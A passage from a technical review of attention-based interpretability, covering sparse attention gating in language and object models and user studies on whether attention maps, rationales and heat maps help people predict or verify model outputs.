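output for word i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼαᵢⱼvⱼ

The function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Gumbel-Softmax lets the gates learn by gradient descent.

Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's prediction error. The pressure to close gates grows while the error is under the limit and eases when the error rises above it.

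The method closed nearly all the gates. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, kept 0.22% of its links, and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The limits allowed the error to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. At those limits, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, rises by roughly 2% and 4%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

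Having fewer links made it easier to find the parts of the model responsible for a particular behaviour. Draye and colleagues ranked the attention heads by importance and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 copied a string of letters, it took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

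In another test, the researchers used the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' and looked for the heads that carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small". They found more than forty in the original GPT-2 and five in the sparse version. Analysing an example this way took minutes instead of hours.

A small percentage can still be a lot of links. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so 0.22% of the links in a 64-word text is between 650 and 1,300, depending on how one counts the possible links. OLMo has 1,024 heads, so if it uses 0.44% of its links on a 512-word text, more than half a million remain. A person can read the few links that matter for one answer, but only after a program has picked them out.

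The sparse model is also not a simplified version of the original. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40–50%. Individual links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The findings therefore apply only to the sparse model, and an operator who wants to rely on them has to deploy that version. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

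Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, leave the model as it is and have another language model write short Python programs that imitate its attention heads. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of three language models. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these programs raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case, so the programs miss some of what the heads do.

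### Sparse links between objects

Draye and colleagues took their gates from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), an earlier transformer trained to predict how each object in a scene will move next. Its attention links determine which other objects each prediction takes into account. If two balls are far apart, neither should affect the prediction for the other, but a link should appear when they are about to collide.

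With several layers, counting the links in each layer separately isn't enough. Information about the cloth could pass to the kettle in layer 1 and from the kettle to the knife in layer 2, without any direct link from the cloth to the knife. SPARTAN therefore penalises the number of paths. If Aˡ is the table of open gates in layer l and I is the identity matrix, which represents the bypass around attention, the number of paths between each pair of objects is:

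paths = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

In SPARTAN, a zero in the matrix product means that no chain of open gates connects the two objects. Attention rollout multiplies almost the same matrices, but with soft weights, so the entries of its product are almost never exactly zero. As with the language models, SPARTAN's training minimises the expected number of paths while keeping the prediction error within a limit, which here is the error of a model with every link open.

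Lei and colleagues tested the model on a version of the video game Pong, on a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, and on recorded traffic. They compared the model's links with the true ones or, for traffic, with human judgements. The table gives the prediction error and the average number of wrong links, whether missing or extra.

| | Error, SPARTAN | Error, ordinary transformer | Wrong links, SPARTAN | Wrong links, ordinary transformer |
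|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| Physics simulation | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

SPARTAN had far fewer wrong links than the ordinary transformer, with little or no loss of accuracy, even though the comparison favored the ordinary transformer. That model's attention is soft, so the researchers had to choose a threshold above which a weight counts as a link, and they picked the one that best matched the true links. This is good evidence that sparse training can make attention between objects a more accurate record of what affects what, at least when the model is given the objects and doesn't have to find them itself.

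The links do not prove cause and effect. The draft of *SPARTAN* calls them "local causal structures", but the abstract of the published version (2025) uses the more cautious "context-dependent interaction structures".

### Why sparse attention is weaker evidence than a one-hot choice

As with sparsemax, items whose links stay open still share the attention weight, and their soft weights may be a poor measure of what each item contributed.

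An item behind a closed gate can also still affect the output, because the model applies the gates after softmax, and softmax divides by a total that includes those items. Suppose a head scores only the knife and the cloth, the exponentials of their scores are 3 and 1, and the cloth's gate is closed. The knife's weight is then 3/4. If someone removes the cloth, the knife's weight rises to 1 and the output grows by a third. The formula in SPARTAN has the same property, so a path count of zero doesn't quite guarantee that one object has no effect on another. Rescaling the open weights to sum to one would fix this, but a model trained without that step might need retraining.

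A single link is more informative in a Transformer Program, because if a head attends to position 2, that position is the nearest one that fits a rule printed in the code. Friedman and colleagues also tried rules that pair a query value with several key values. The resulting programs performed about as well but were harder to understand. This is the most direct comparison in these studies between one-hot rules and rules that are merely sparser than soft attention, but the experiment was preliminary and the researchers judged the programs' clarity themselves.

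However, Transformer Programs differ from sparse language models in more than their attention. They also have named variables and small look-up tables, whereas the language models keep their long vectors and ordinary layers. The variables and tables may account for much of the programs' readability.

One-hot attention also has a disadvantage, because every head must always select something. In the sparse GPT-2, most words have no open link in a given head, so forcing a choice would add useless links. Transformer Programs handle this by attending to the start of the sequence when nothing fits the rule.

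### Scale, and the missing tests on photographs

Fully discrete models have remained tiny. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum string length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, their programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers on the hardest task.

Training seems to be the main obstacle. A two-layer program can reverse a string perfectly, but models that started from random settings got only about 24% of the symbols right. Setting the attention heads to the known solution by hand brought two of three models to 99.9%. Leaving only the second head's matching rule random lowered accuracy to between 19% and 40%.

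Some tasks are also awkward to express in this form. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct ranking program by hand, but with six symbols, doubling the sequence length makes its look-up table about 64 times larger. Checking can also take much longer as inputs grow. For one program, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and hadn't finished after eight hours on length eight.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) present a newer design meant to produce shorter code. They also anneal attention towards hard choices, but each of their variables is a single number. They then test whether each head follows one of two patterns, such as copying from a fixed distance back, and fit a short formula to each arithmetic step. The resulting program is easier to read than a direct conversion, but because it is reconstructed from the model's behaviour, it could differ from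 the model on unusual inputs. So far, the method has handled only algorithmic tasks.

Sparse attention has scaled much better. Besides OLMo-7B, Draye and colleagues adapted a model that reads up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), and the sparse version found facts hidden in long texts about as well as the original. Training took only 7 days on one graphics processor for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo. But sparse models can be checked less completely, because an auditor gets a shorter list of links to investigate rather than a program to read from start to finish. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such methods make models easier to analyse but not "completely or immediately understandable".

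None of these studies used photographs. SPARTAN comes closest, but it was given the true outline of every object in its two simulated worlds, and its traffic data consists of vehicle positions and road lines. A model for real kitchens would first have to find the objects, which would introduce errors.

An auditor might still be able to check the reasoning after that step. If a discrete program received only the types of three objects, each from a list of 20, an auditor could test all 8,000 possible inputs. With ten objects, there would be about 10 trillion. Even a complete test would cover only the step from object names to "safe" or "unsafe", so it wouldn't reveal that the detector had mistaken a knife for a spoon.

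## Do people predict a model better from sharper explanations?

People can read the word "knife" faster than a grid of nine weights, but only experiments can show whether they also learn more about the model from the word. Nearly all the relevant experiments use text, and their explanations are words picked from a film review or a sentence, so the results are only indirect evidence about one-hot attention over objects.

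### Predicting the model instead of rating the explanation

The usual test is forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, specify that people have to predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. If the kitchen model labels a photograph of a butter knife "unsafe", a participant who predicts "unsafe" is right, even though the kitchen is safe.

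Asking people which explanation they prefer, as Tilli and Vu did with sets of objects from scene graphs, is simpler but may not show whether they can predict the model. Someone may like the record "knife" because knives are dangerous, without knowing whether the model responds to the blade or to the blue handle, which they would need to know to predict the label for a knife with a red handle.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), the same undergraduates rated explanations from 1 to 7 and predicted how the model would respond to a slightly altered input, across 39 tests. The ratings did not indicate which explanations helped. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes zero. Explanations that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly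 improve predictions.

This limits what we can learn from the user study in *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024). *InterpretCC* uses a Gumbel-Softmax selector that decides separately for each input feature whether to keep it. To predict whether students would pass an online course, the selector kept only about 10% of 45 features, such as the number of clicks on videos. The researchers showed 56 teachers the predictions for four students, each explained by a short text and a graph, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The selector averaged 3.78, and a version that selects whole groups of features averaged 3.41. Two other interpretable models, which use all the features, averaged 3.38 and 3.20.

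The teachers never had to predict anything, so the study shows only that they liked the shorter explanations. The researchers also had to heavily rework the other models' explanations for a non-technical audience, and they acknowledge that the presentation may have influenced the ratings.

Simulation tests can mislead too, because participants can usually match a model that is right 90% of the time by working out the right answer themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so anyone who always gave the true answer would match the model only half the time. They also measured how well people predicted the model before showing them any explanations. With these controls, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on tables of personal data. No other method clearly helped there, and none clearly helped on film reviews.

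An explanation can also give the answer away. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes one that highlights the first word of a text when the model's answer is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Anyone who learned this code could predict every answer without knowing how the model works. This is also encoding, but the code gives the answer to a person instead of the predictor. To prevent this, researchers can show explanations only while participants are learning about the model, then test them on new inputs without explanations.

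### Guessing from a handful of words

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) is the most direct comparison of soft, sparse and hard attention that uses human participants. It treats an explanation as a message. An explainer picks words from a text, and a "layperson" uses those words to guess the classifier's answer. The score is the share of texts on which the layperson's answer matches the classifier's. The layperson was a simple program in some experiments and a person in others.

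The human experiment used 200 film reviews and 200 pairs of sentences. The classifier labelled each review as positive or negative, and each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two people judged the reviews and two others judged the pairs. They saw only the selected words, shuffled into a cloud, and, for the pairs, the full second sentence.

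With softmax, the message was the five words with the largest weights (four for sentence pairs). With sparsemax, it was either the same number of top words or every word with a weight above zero, which the paper calls selective attention. The two hard selectors, Bernoulli and HardKuma (named after the probability distributions they use), either keep or drop each word, so their choices are hard but not one-hot.

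| | Reviews: words shown | Reviews: people matched the model | Sentence pairs: words shown | Sentence pairs: people matched the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, top words | 5 | 89.3% | 4 | 72.0% |
| Sparsemax, top words | 5 | 89.0% | 4 | 68.3% |
| Sparsemax, all words above zero | 12.8 | 87.8% | 8.0 | 72.3% |
| HardKuma | 24.3 | 83.8% | 6.4 | 79.3% |
| Bernoulli | 39.4 | 79.0% | 15.2 | 74.5% |

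On the reviews, soft and sparse attention did equally well, since the difference between 89.3% and 89.0% is one guess out of 400. Both hard selectors did worse. On the sentence pairs, both hard selectors did better than softmax, and HardKuma did best.

Neither result shows whether hard attention itself makes explanations better or worse. Treviso and Martins warn that scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and only the two sparsemax rows in this table meet that condition. The classifiers also differed in accuracy on sentence pairs, where HardKuma was right 85.5% of the time and softmax 78.3%.

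The difference in accuracy matters because people seem to have been solving the task themselves. They gave the true answer for 82.8% of the pairs and the model's answer for 72.0% with the softmax words, compared with 87.5% and 79.3% with the HardKuma words. People who mostly answer correctly will agree more often with a more accurate classifier, even if they learn nothing about it from the explanation.

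The messages also differed in length. The first sentence of a pair averages 14 words, so the Bernoulli selector passed on nearly all of it. In the two sparsemax rows, which share a classifier, lengthening the message from 4 words to 8 raised the match on sentence pairs by 4 points, but lengthening it from 5 words to about 13 lowered the match slightly on reviews.

Shuffling the words probably hurt the longer messages most. From one positive review, a sparse model selected "funniest", "great", "wrong", "worth" and "not", and someone reading the shuffled words can't tell what "not" referred to. A 39-word message has many more such ambiguities. A real user would normally see the words in context, which might remove some of the hard selectors' disadvantage on reviews.

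With so few annotators, each person had to judge the same 200 texts under every kind of explanation, and may have remembered some of the texts. Their reported confidence was also inconsistent. On reviews, the softmax words overlapped by 85% with those from a method that repeatedly deletes the most-attended word. Yet the annotators said they were unsure about 23% of the softmax explanations and only 5% of the other method's.

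The experiment is also limited as evidence about heat maps, because nobody in it saw one. The "soft" message was a short list of words without their weights, much like the output of a hard selector. People guessed the softmax classifier's answers well from five words, but the classifier used a blend of every word in the review, and the list left out whatever the other words contributed.

The highest score on reviews came from an explainer that Treviso and Martins trained together with the program that did the guessing. People matched the model 96.8% of the time from an average of 2.7 words, such as "bland badly something" for a negative review. During training, this explainer sometimes received the classifier's answer, so it could learn to signal the answer instead of showing what led to it. When the researchers gave it the answer every time, the program's guesses on reviews were 99.9% correct,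 but the explainer reused a much smaller set of words. On sentence pairs, the jointly trained explainer had the lowest score of all, with people matching the model only 58.0% of the time. Treviso and Martins describe success in this game as a criterion for how plausible an explanation is, which seems right, but success doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Are shorter explanations clearer?

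Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested length more carefully. They used Gumbel-Softmax to train a selector that keeps a set share of the words in a film review, from 10% to 50%, and passes only those words to the classifier. They then asked 110 crowdworkers to guess whether reviews were positive or negative. Some saw the selected words in their original order, with dots in place of the rest. The others saw randomly chosen stretches of text of the same total length. No worker saw the same review twice.

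The table gives the workers' F1 score on negative reviews.

| Share of words shown | Selected words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When people saw only the 10% of words that the selector chose, they answered correctly about 61% of the time overall, compared with 63% for random words. The selected words became clearly more useful as people saw more of them, but the gains levelled off at around 40% of the words. The shortest explanations were the least helpful, at least for this selector.

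But this result is hard to reconcile with the previous study, in which people who saw five words from reviews averaging 280 words, or less than 2% of the text, matched the model 89% of the time. The two studies used different reviews and workers, and they also selected words differently. Shen and colleagues trained their selector to prefer unbroken phrases, while top attention weights tend to pick out single, emotionally loaded words such as "excellent", so the choice of words may matter more than the number shown.

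Shen and colleagues also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the workers never had to predict a mistake and could do well just by understanding the review. The experiment is good evidence of how much text people need to recognise an opinion, but weaker evidence of how well they understand the model.

### Predicting without the explanation in view

Pruthi and colleagues ran the stricter kind of test, in which explanations are available only during learning. They split 30 crowdworkers into three groups and gave each person 60 film reviews. For the first 40, the workers saw the model's answer with some words highlighted. One group's highlights came from attention, another's came from LIME, and the third's were random. The workers then predicted the model's answers for the remaining 20 reviews, which had no highlights. The model had misclassified half of the reviews.

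| Highlights during learning | Correct predictions of the model |
|---|---|
| Attention | 69% |
| LIME | 68% |
| Random | 75% |

The group shown random highlights did best, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If attention and random highlights were equally useful, a gap at least this large would still appear about 14% of the time. The study had so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from attention highlights, but it does rule out that they made the model's behavior obvious.

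All three groups scored above 50%, which is what a perfect judge of film reviews would get, so they either learned something about the model's mistakes or made some of the same mistakes. We can't tell which, because there was no test before the learning phase.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), no explanation significantly improved people's predictions of a model's answers, even though they could experiment with the model. The 173 participants edited hotel reviews and watched the answer change as they typed. The models judged whether each review was genuine or fake, which people find hard to tell, so participants couldn't rely much on their own answers. For a model built on the language model BERT, they predicted correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them. Explanations did not help significantly even for a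 simple linear model, which adds up a weight for each word.

Some explanations did help people change the model's output. One group saw highlights and lists of telltale words from a linear model that imitated the BERT model. In later tests without those aids, they reversed the answer for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. You can know that deleting "my husband" will push a review towards "genuine" without being able to add up all the other clues. Similarly, someone might learn that covering the knife turns "unsafe" into "safe" and still be unable to predict the label for a new kitchen. An auditor who wants to correct a model may need different explanations from one who wants to predict its output. Arora and colleagues did not test attention weights, so we can't use their results to rank soft and hard attention.

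### Programs in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often train a program to do the predicting. Pruthi and colleagues did this with thousands of examples and found clear differences between explanations. After training on 2,000 examples, one program matched the model on 92.6% of new reviews if the training examples had no highlights, 92.4% if they had random highlights and 95.2% if they had attention highlights. The misleading first-word code did not help, because the program did not see explanations during the test.

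The study also varied the sharpness of the explanation, which few others do. The student did about equally well whether it learned from the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of words by attention weight, with accuracies between 94.6% and 95.3%. When it received all the weights instead of the top 10% of words, accuracy rose by 0.9 points with 500 examples and by 0.1 with 2,000. For the student, a full soft map was therefore at least as informative as a sharp selection. But the student is a program that can use hundreds of small weights, which a person looking at a heat map probably can't do.

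The explanations that work best for programs may not work best for people. Attention highlights were the best for this student program, but people who learned from them did no better than those with random highlights. Treviso and Martins found a sharper disagreement on sentence pairs, where the order reversed. A program's guesses agreed with the classifier 88.0% of the time with the top sparsemax words and 71.5% with the HardKuma words, while people's guesses agreed 68.3% of the time with the sparsemax words and 79.3% with the HardKuma words.

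*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares simulated users with real ones on three tasks, to check that the simulated users do relatively well with the explanations that help people. The human results for forward simulation come from Hase and Bansal, and are a weak basis for comparison because most of the differences they measured were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

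Language models can read an explanation in words, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these stand-ins for people can predict a classifier's answers without using it. In the study, four language models predicted the answers of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored above 70% when it had only the task description and the names of the classes. To do that, it must have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the items the classifier got wrong. For three of the four language models, adding explanations raised scores only slightly.

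Very different explanations could also get the same score. In one test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, two methods both averaged 71.2%, although one described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other with "Scholarship" and "Professor". A language model given the record "knife" and asked to predict the kitchen label could likewise answer from its prior knowledge of knives.

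One possible fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the language model has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for leaking the answer. A fake explanation that only named the predicted class scored higher than every genuine method of the same type. They recommend including such a fake in every test of this kind, along with more of the classifier's errors and tasks that the language model can't easily solve by itself.

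The study did not include attention maps, and its language models were fairly small (at most 15 billion parameters) and did not reason step by step. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.

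## Do image explanations help people judge a model?

In the text studies, sharper explanations gave people no consistent advantage. Explanations of images could help more, because a person can quickly compare a highlighted region with the rest of a photograph. Several groups have tested whether heat maps, image parts and objects help people judge a model. Most of these explanations come from methods such as Grad-CAM, which analyse a model after it has answered, rather than from attention weights. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people read explanations than of what attention reveals.

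### Relevant regions and wrong answers

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested attention maps from a model that answers questions about photographs. People saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. They were right 57.18% of the time without an attention map and 56.87% with one. Guessing would give about 50%.

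People expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the picture that a person would need. This rule was sensible but didn't work, because the maps were about as relevant when the model was wrong as when it was right. Ray and colleagues measured relevance as the correlation between the model's map and human attention, using data from Das and colleagues. It averaged 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. In one example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a "pickup". The map showed that the model had found the truck, but didn't show whether it had recognised the type.

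The map also left out the model's attention weights on the 36 object vectors from a detector and showed only those on the 49 grid cells.

The researchers then added error maps. To make them, they trained a second network to predict when the model would fail, and used Grad-CAM to mark the regions that contributed most to a prediction of failure. If the error map and the attention map both cover the truck, this warns people that the model may have misread it. The table shows how often people correctly predicted whether the model would be right.

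| Shown with the photograph and question | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Map from the most helpful attention head, plus error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Map trained to imitate human attention, plus error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

The abstract reports a 30% improvement, but average accuracy rose by only about three points. Most of the gain came from questions the model got wrong. With the first combination, people did worse than before on questions the model got right, so they had partly just become more suspicious of the model. Both combinations also changed the attention map, and no group saw the new attention maps alone, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the error maps. The second network predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, so showing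 people the words "probably wrong" might have helped them more than a map.

Making the attention map more human-like did not solve the problem, because the map's correlation with human attention rose to nearly the same level whether the model was right (0.57) or wrong (0.54).

### Do people trust separate image parts too easily?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared heat maps with explanations that show separate parts of an image. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly on photographs of 200 bird species, and tested four methods:

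- Grad-CAM produces a heat map after the model has answered.
- BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and shows the evidence as a heat map.
- ProtoPNet finds the parts of a photograph that best match stored parts of training photographs, such as a wing, and adds up the similarities.
- ProtoTree works through a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether such a part is present.

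In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the right answer, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for birds:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
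| Accepted a right prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right answer, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right answer, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. The result is evidence of misplaced trust, but not that the explanations caused it, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left that group out because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

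The results don't favour separate parts over heat maps either. In the first task, the gap between how often people accepted right predictions and how often they accepted wrong ones was widest for ProtoPNet (about 20 points) and narrowest for ProtoTree (about 3), though both methods show separate parts. In the second task, people did best with Grad-CAM, a heat map, when the model was right.

An exact explanation can also be hard to read. BagNet always chooses the class with the strongest total evidence, so people could in principle find its answer by picking the reddest of four maps. They found it 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's ratings of how alike two image parts were. Even so, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points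 more accurate.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the questions in *HIVE*. They say that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means, and that the study relied on differences between bird species that participants may not have known. They also object that the study hid the models' scores and marked image parts with rectangles. A rectangle can include part of a bird even when the model responded only to the background beside it.

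The criticism of the rectangles matters for any object-level record, since a box around a knife may also contain the cloth. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the area where the model's response was strongest. They showed people pairs of marked parts and asked which was better. This question is easier to answer, but it tests only plausibility.

### Showing people the objects in a game

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of whole objects for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. They locate each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paint it out in the background colour and measure the change in the agent's estimate of future reward:

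influence = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the reward it will get after taking action a in scene s. Suppose the estimate is 10. If painting out a row of pellets lowers it to 7, the pellets have an influence of +3. If painting out a ghost raises it to 14, the ghost has an influence of −4. The map shades each object according to its influence.

Forty people took part. In the matching task, they watched a five-second clip of the game twice, then saw three frames of an object map and judged whether it came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. Whenever they answered "match", they also had to explain why Pac-Man had moved that way. The paper gives no score for those explanations.

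In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before an important move. Half of the participants then saw three frames as object maps, while a control group saw ordinary screenshots of the same frames. Both groups predicted the next move. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the control group 56.5%, not a significant difference. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the true difference could be between about −6 and +9 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. The maps also left out the walls and didn't make clear what each object was.

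One of the ten clips shows how an object map might help. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In the control group, 75% predicted left, because they would have gone for the cherry themselves. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted down, and their explanations mentioned the dark shading on the pellets. In another clip, however, the screenshot group did better.

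Iyer and colleagues compared showing people object maps with showing them no explanation. They also printed a pixel map beside an object map and judged the object map clearer themselves, but they did not test pixel maps on people. The experiment therefore leaves open whether object maps are better than pixel maps.

### Testing what people infer from a map

A map can highlight an object without showing why that object matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but researchers had tested only three with further experiments.

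Atrey and colleagues then changed the games themselves to test three explanations: two kinds of pixel map and the object maps of Iyer and colleagues.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A map of one agent was bright around a gap in the wall, and researchers moved the gap sideways to test whether the agent had learned to aim at gaps. The brightness did not follow the gap consistently, so that explanation of the brightness doesn't hold for gaps in general.

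In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers changed the display in four ways, for instance by freezing it or showing random numbers. Each change lowered the agent's performance by a different amount, but the score stayed almost equally bright in the object maps. The maps therefore didn't show how much the agent depended on the score.

Tests did not support the third explanation, that enemies became brighter as they approached the player, although it looked that way to people watching the game. Over 1,000 frames, measured brightness had little or no relationship to distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed it.

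These results suggest that object-level records can also mislead people, because the object maps had the same problem as the pixel maps. Someone who reads "knife" in a record might assume that the model recognises knives as dangerous, just as people assumed that the Breakout agent aimed at gaps. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments.

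### The same map drawn three ways

The way a map is drawn also affects people's judgement. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) divided 90 people into three groups. They showed the same Grad-CAM maps to one group as heat maps, to another as contour lines and to the third as binary masks. Binary masks show only the areas above a threshold, so they look like hard selections.

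In each trial, people saw nine versions of a map, each with different settings, and chose all the ones that captured a given object well. When a map matched the object closely, people accepted more versions of the heat maps and contours than of the masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people used the shading to discount less important areas, which a mask doesn't allow. But the nine masks may have differed more from one another than the nine heat maps did, because changing a mask's threshold changes its area, while changing a heat map's colours may leave the bright centre in place.

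People also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (an average of 3.6 out of nine) than of maps that covered too little (2.4). They accepted maps with a few concentrated bright areas more readily than maps with complicated patterns. A reader might therefore approve a tidy highlight that covers the knife and half the counter. The participants judged only whether a map matched an object, so the study doesn't show which drawing would help them understand a model.

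### Learning where, but not what

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how well people understood a model, in experiments with 1,150 participants. People saw five images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole process twice. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of generally eye-catching areas, unrelated to the model.

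There were three tasks. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow. In the second, it told two plant families apart by their leaves. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's output in the last session, for two of the six kinds of map.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
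|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient map) | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

This is the best evidence in this section that people can learn something about a model from a heat map. The gain was largest for huskies and wolves, where the maps showed that the model was using the background instead of the animal. For foxes, none of the six kinds of map helped significantly.

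Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears on both kinds of fox, people still don't know which ear shape leads to which answer. They also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But they tested only three tasks, which differed in other ways too.

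An object name would only partly solve this problem, because it doesn't show which feature of the object mattered. It could even make the husky task harder, because a selector that could choose only between animals would never record the snow. For people to discover this kind of bias, an object-based model needs to include the background among its options.

Simpler maps tended to be more useful for huskies and wolves, but leaves showed no clear pattern. A standard test of faithfulness deletes the highlighted pixels and measures the change in the model's score. Maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and possibly less so. Colin and colleagues also object that *HIVE* simplified some explanations before showing them to people. For example, participants judged only the last two decisions in ProtoTree, although a full explanation can have ten. Complexity makes an explanation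 harder to use, so removing it can make the comparison unfair.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. In the paper's example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, a person can check the route much faster than they could find one.

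Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and check whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. They also did in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, so it isn't an independent test of their theory.

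Their argument is a good reason to expect an object record to help sometimes. If a model answers "unsafe" and the record is "knife", a person can look at the knife. The benefit is limited to "unsafe" answers, since no single object can show that a kitchen is safe. Similarly, a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. The advantage comes from pointing to decisive evidence rather than from one-hot weights, because a heat map with a small bright spot on the knife could be equally helpful.

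An explanation can also help a person verify an answer without helping them audit the model. If the model had responded only to the colour of the knife's handle, the record would still help a person confirm that the kitchen was unsafe, but it wouldn't reveal the flaw in the model. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions, where they consider verification more important than faithfulness. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging and audits.

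*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a document-reading model that uses hard selection. The model draws one box on a scanned page around the region predicted to contain the answer, crops the page to that box, and reads the answer from the crop alone. In a small evaluation, 17 participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones and could often find the correct answer from the explanation. These results fit the verification argument well, because a reader can check a name or a date by reading the box.

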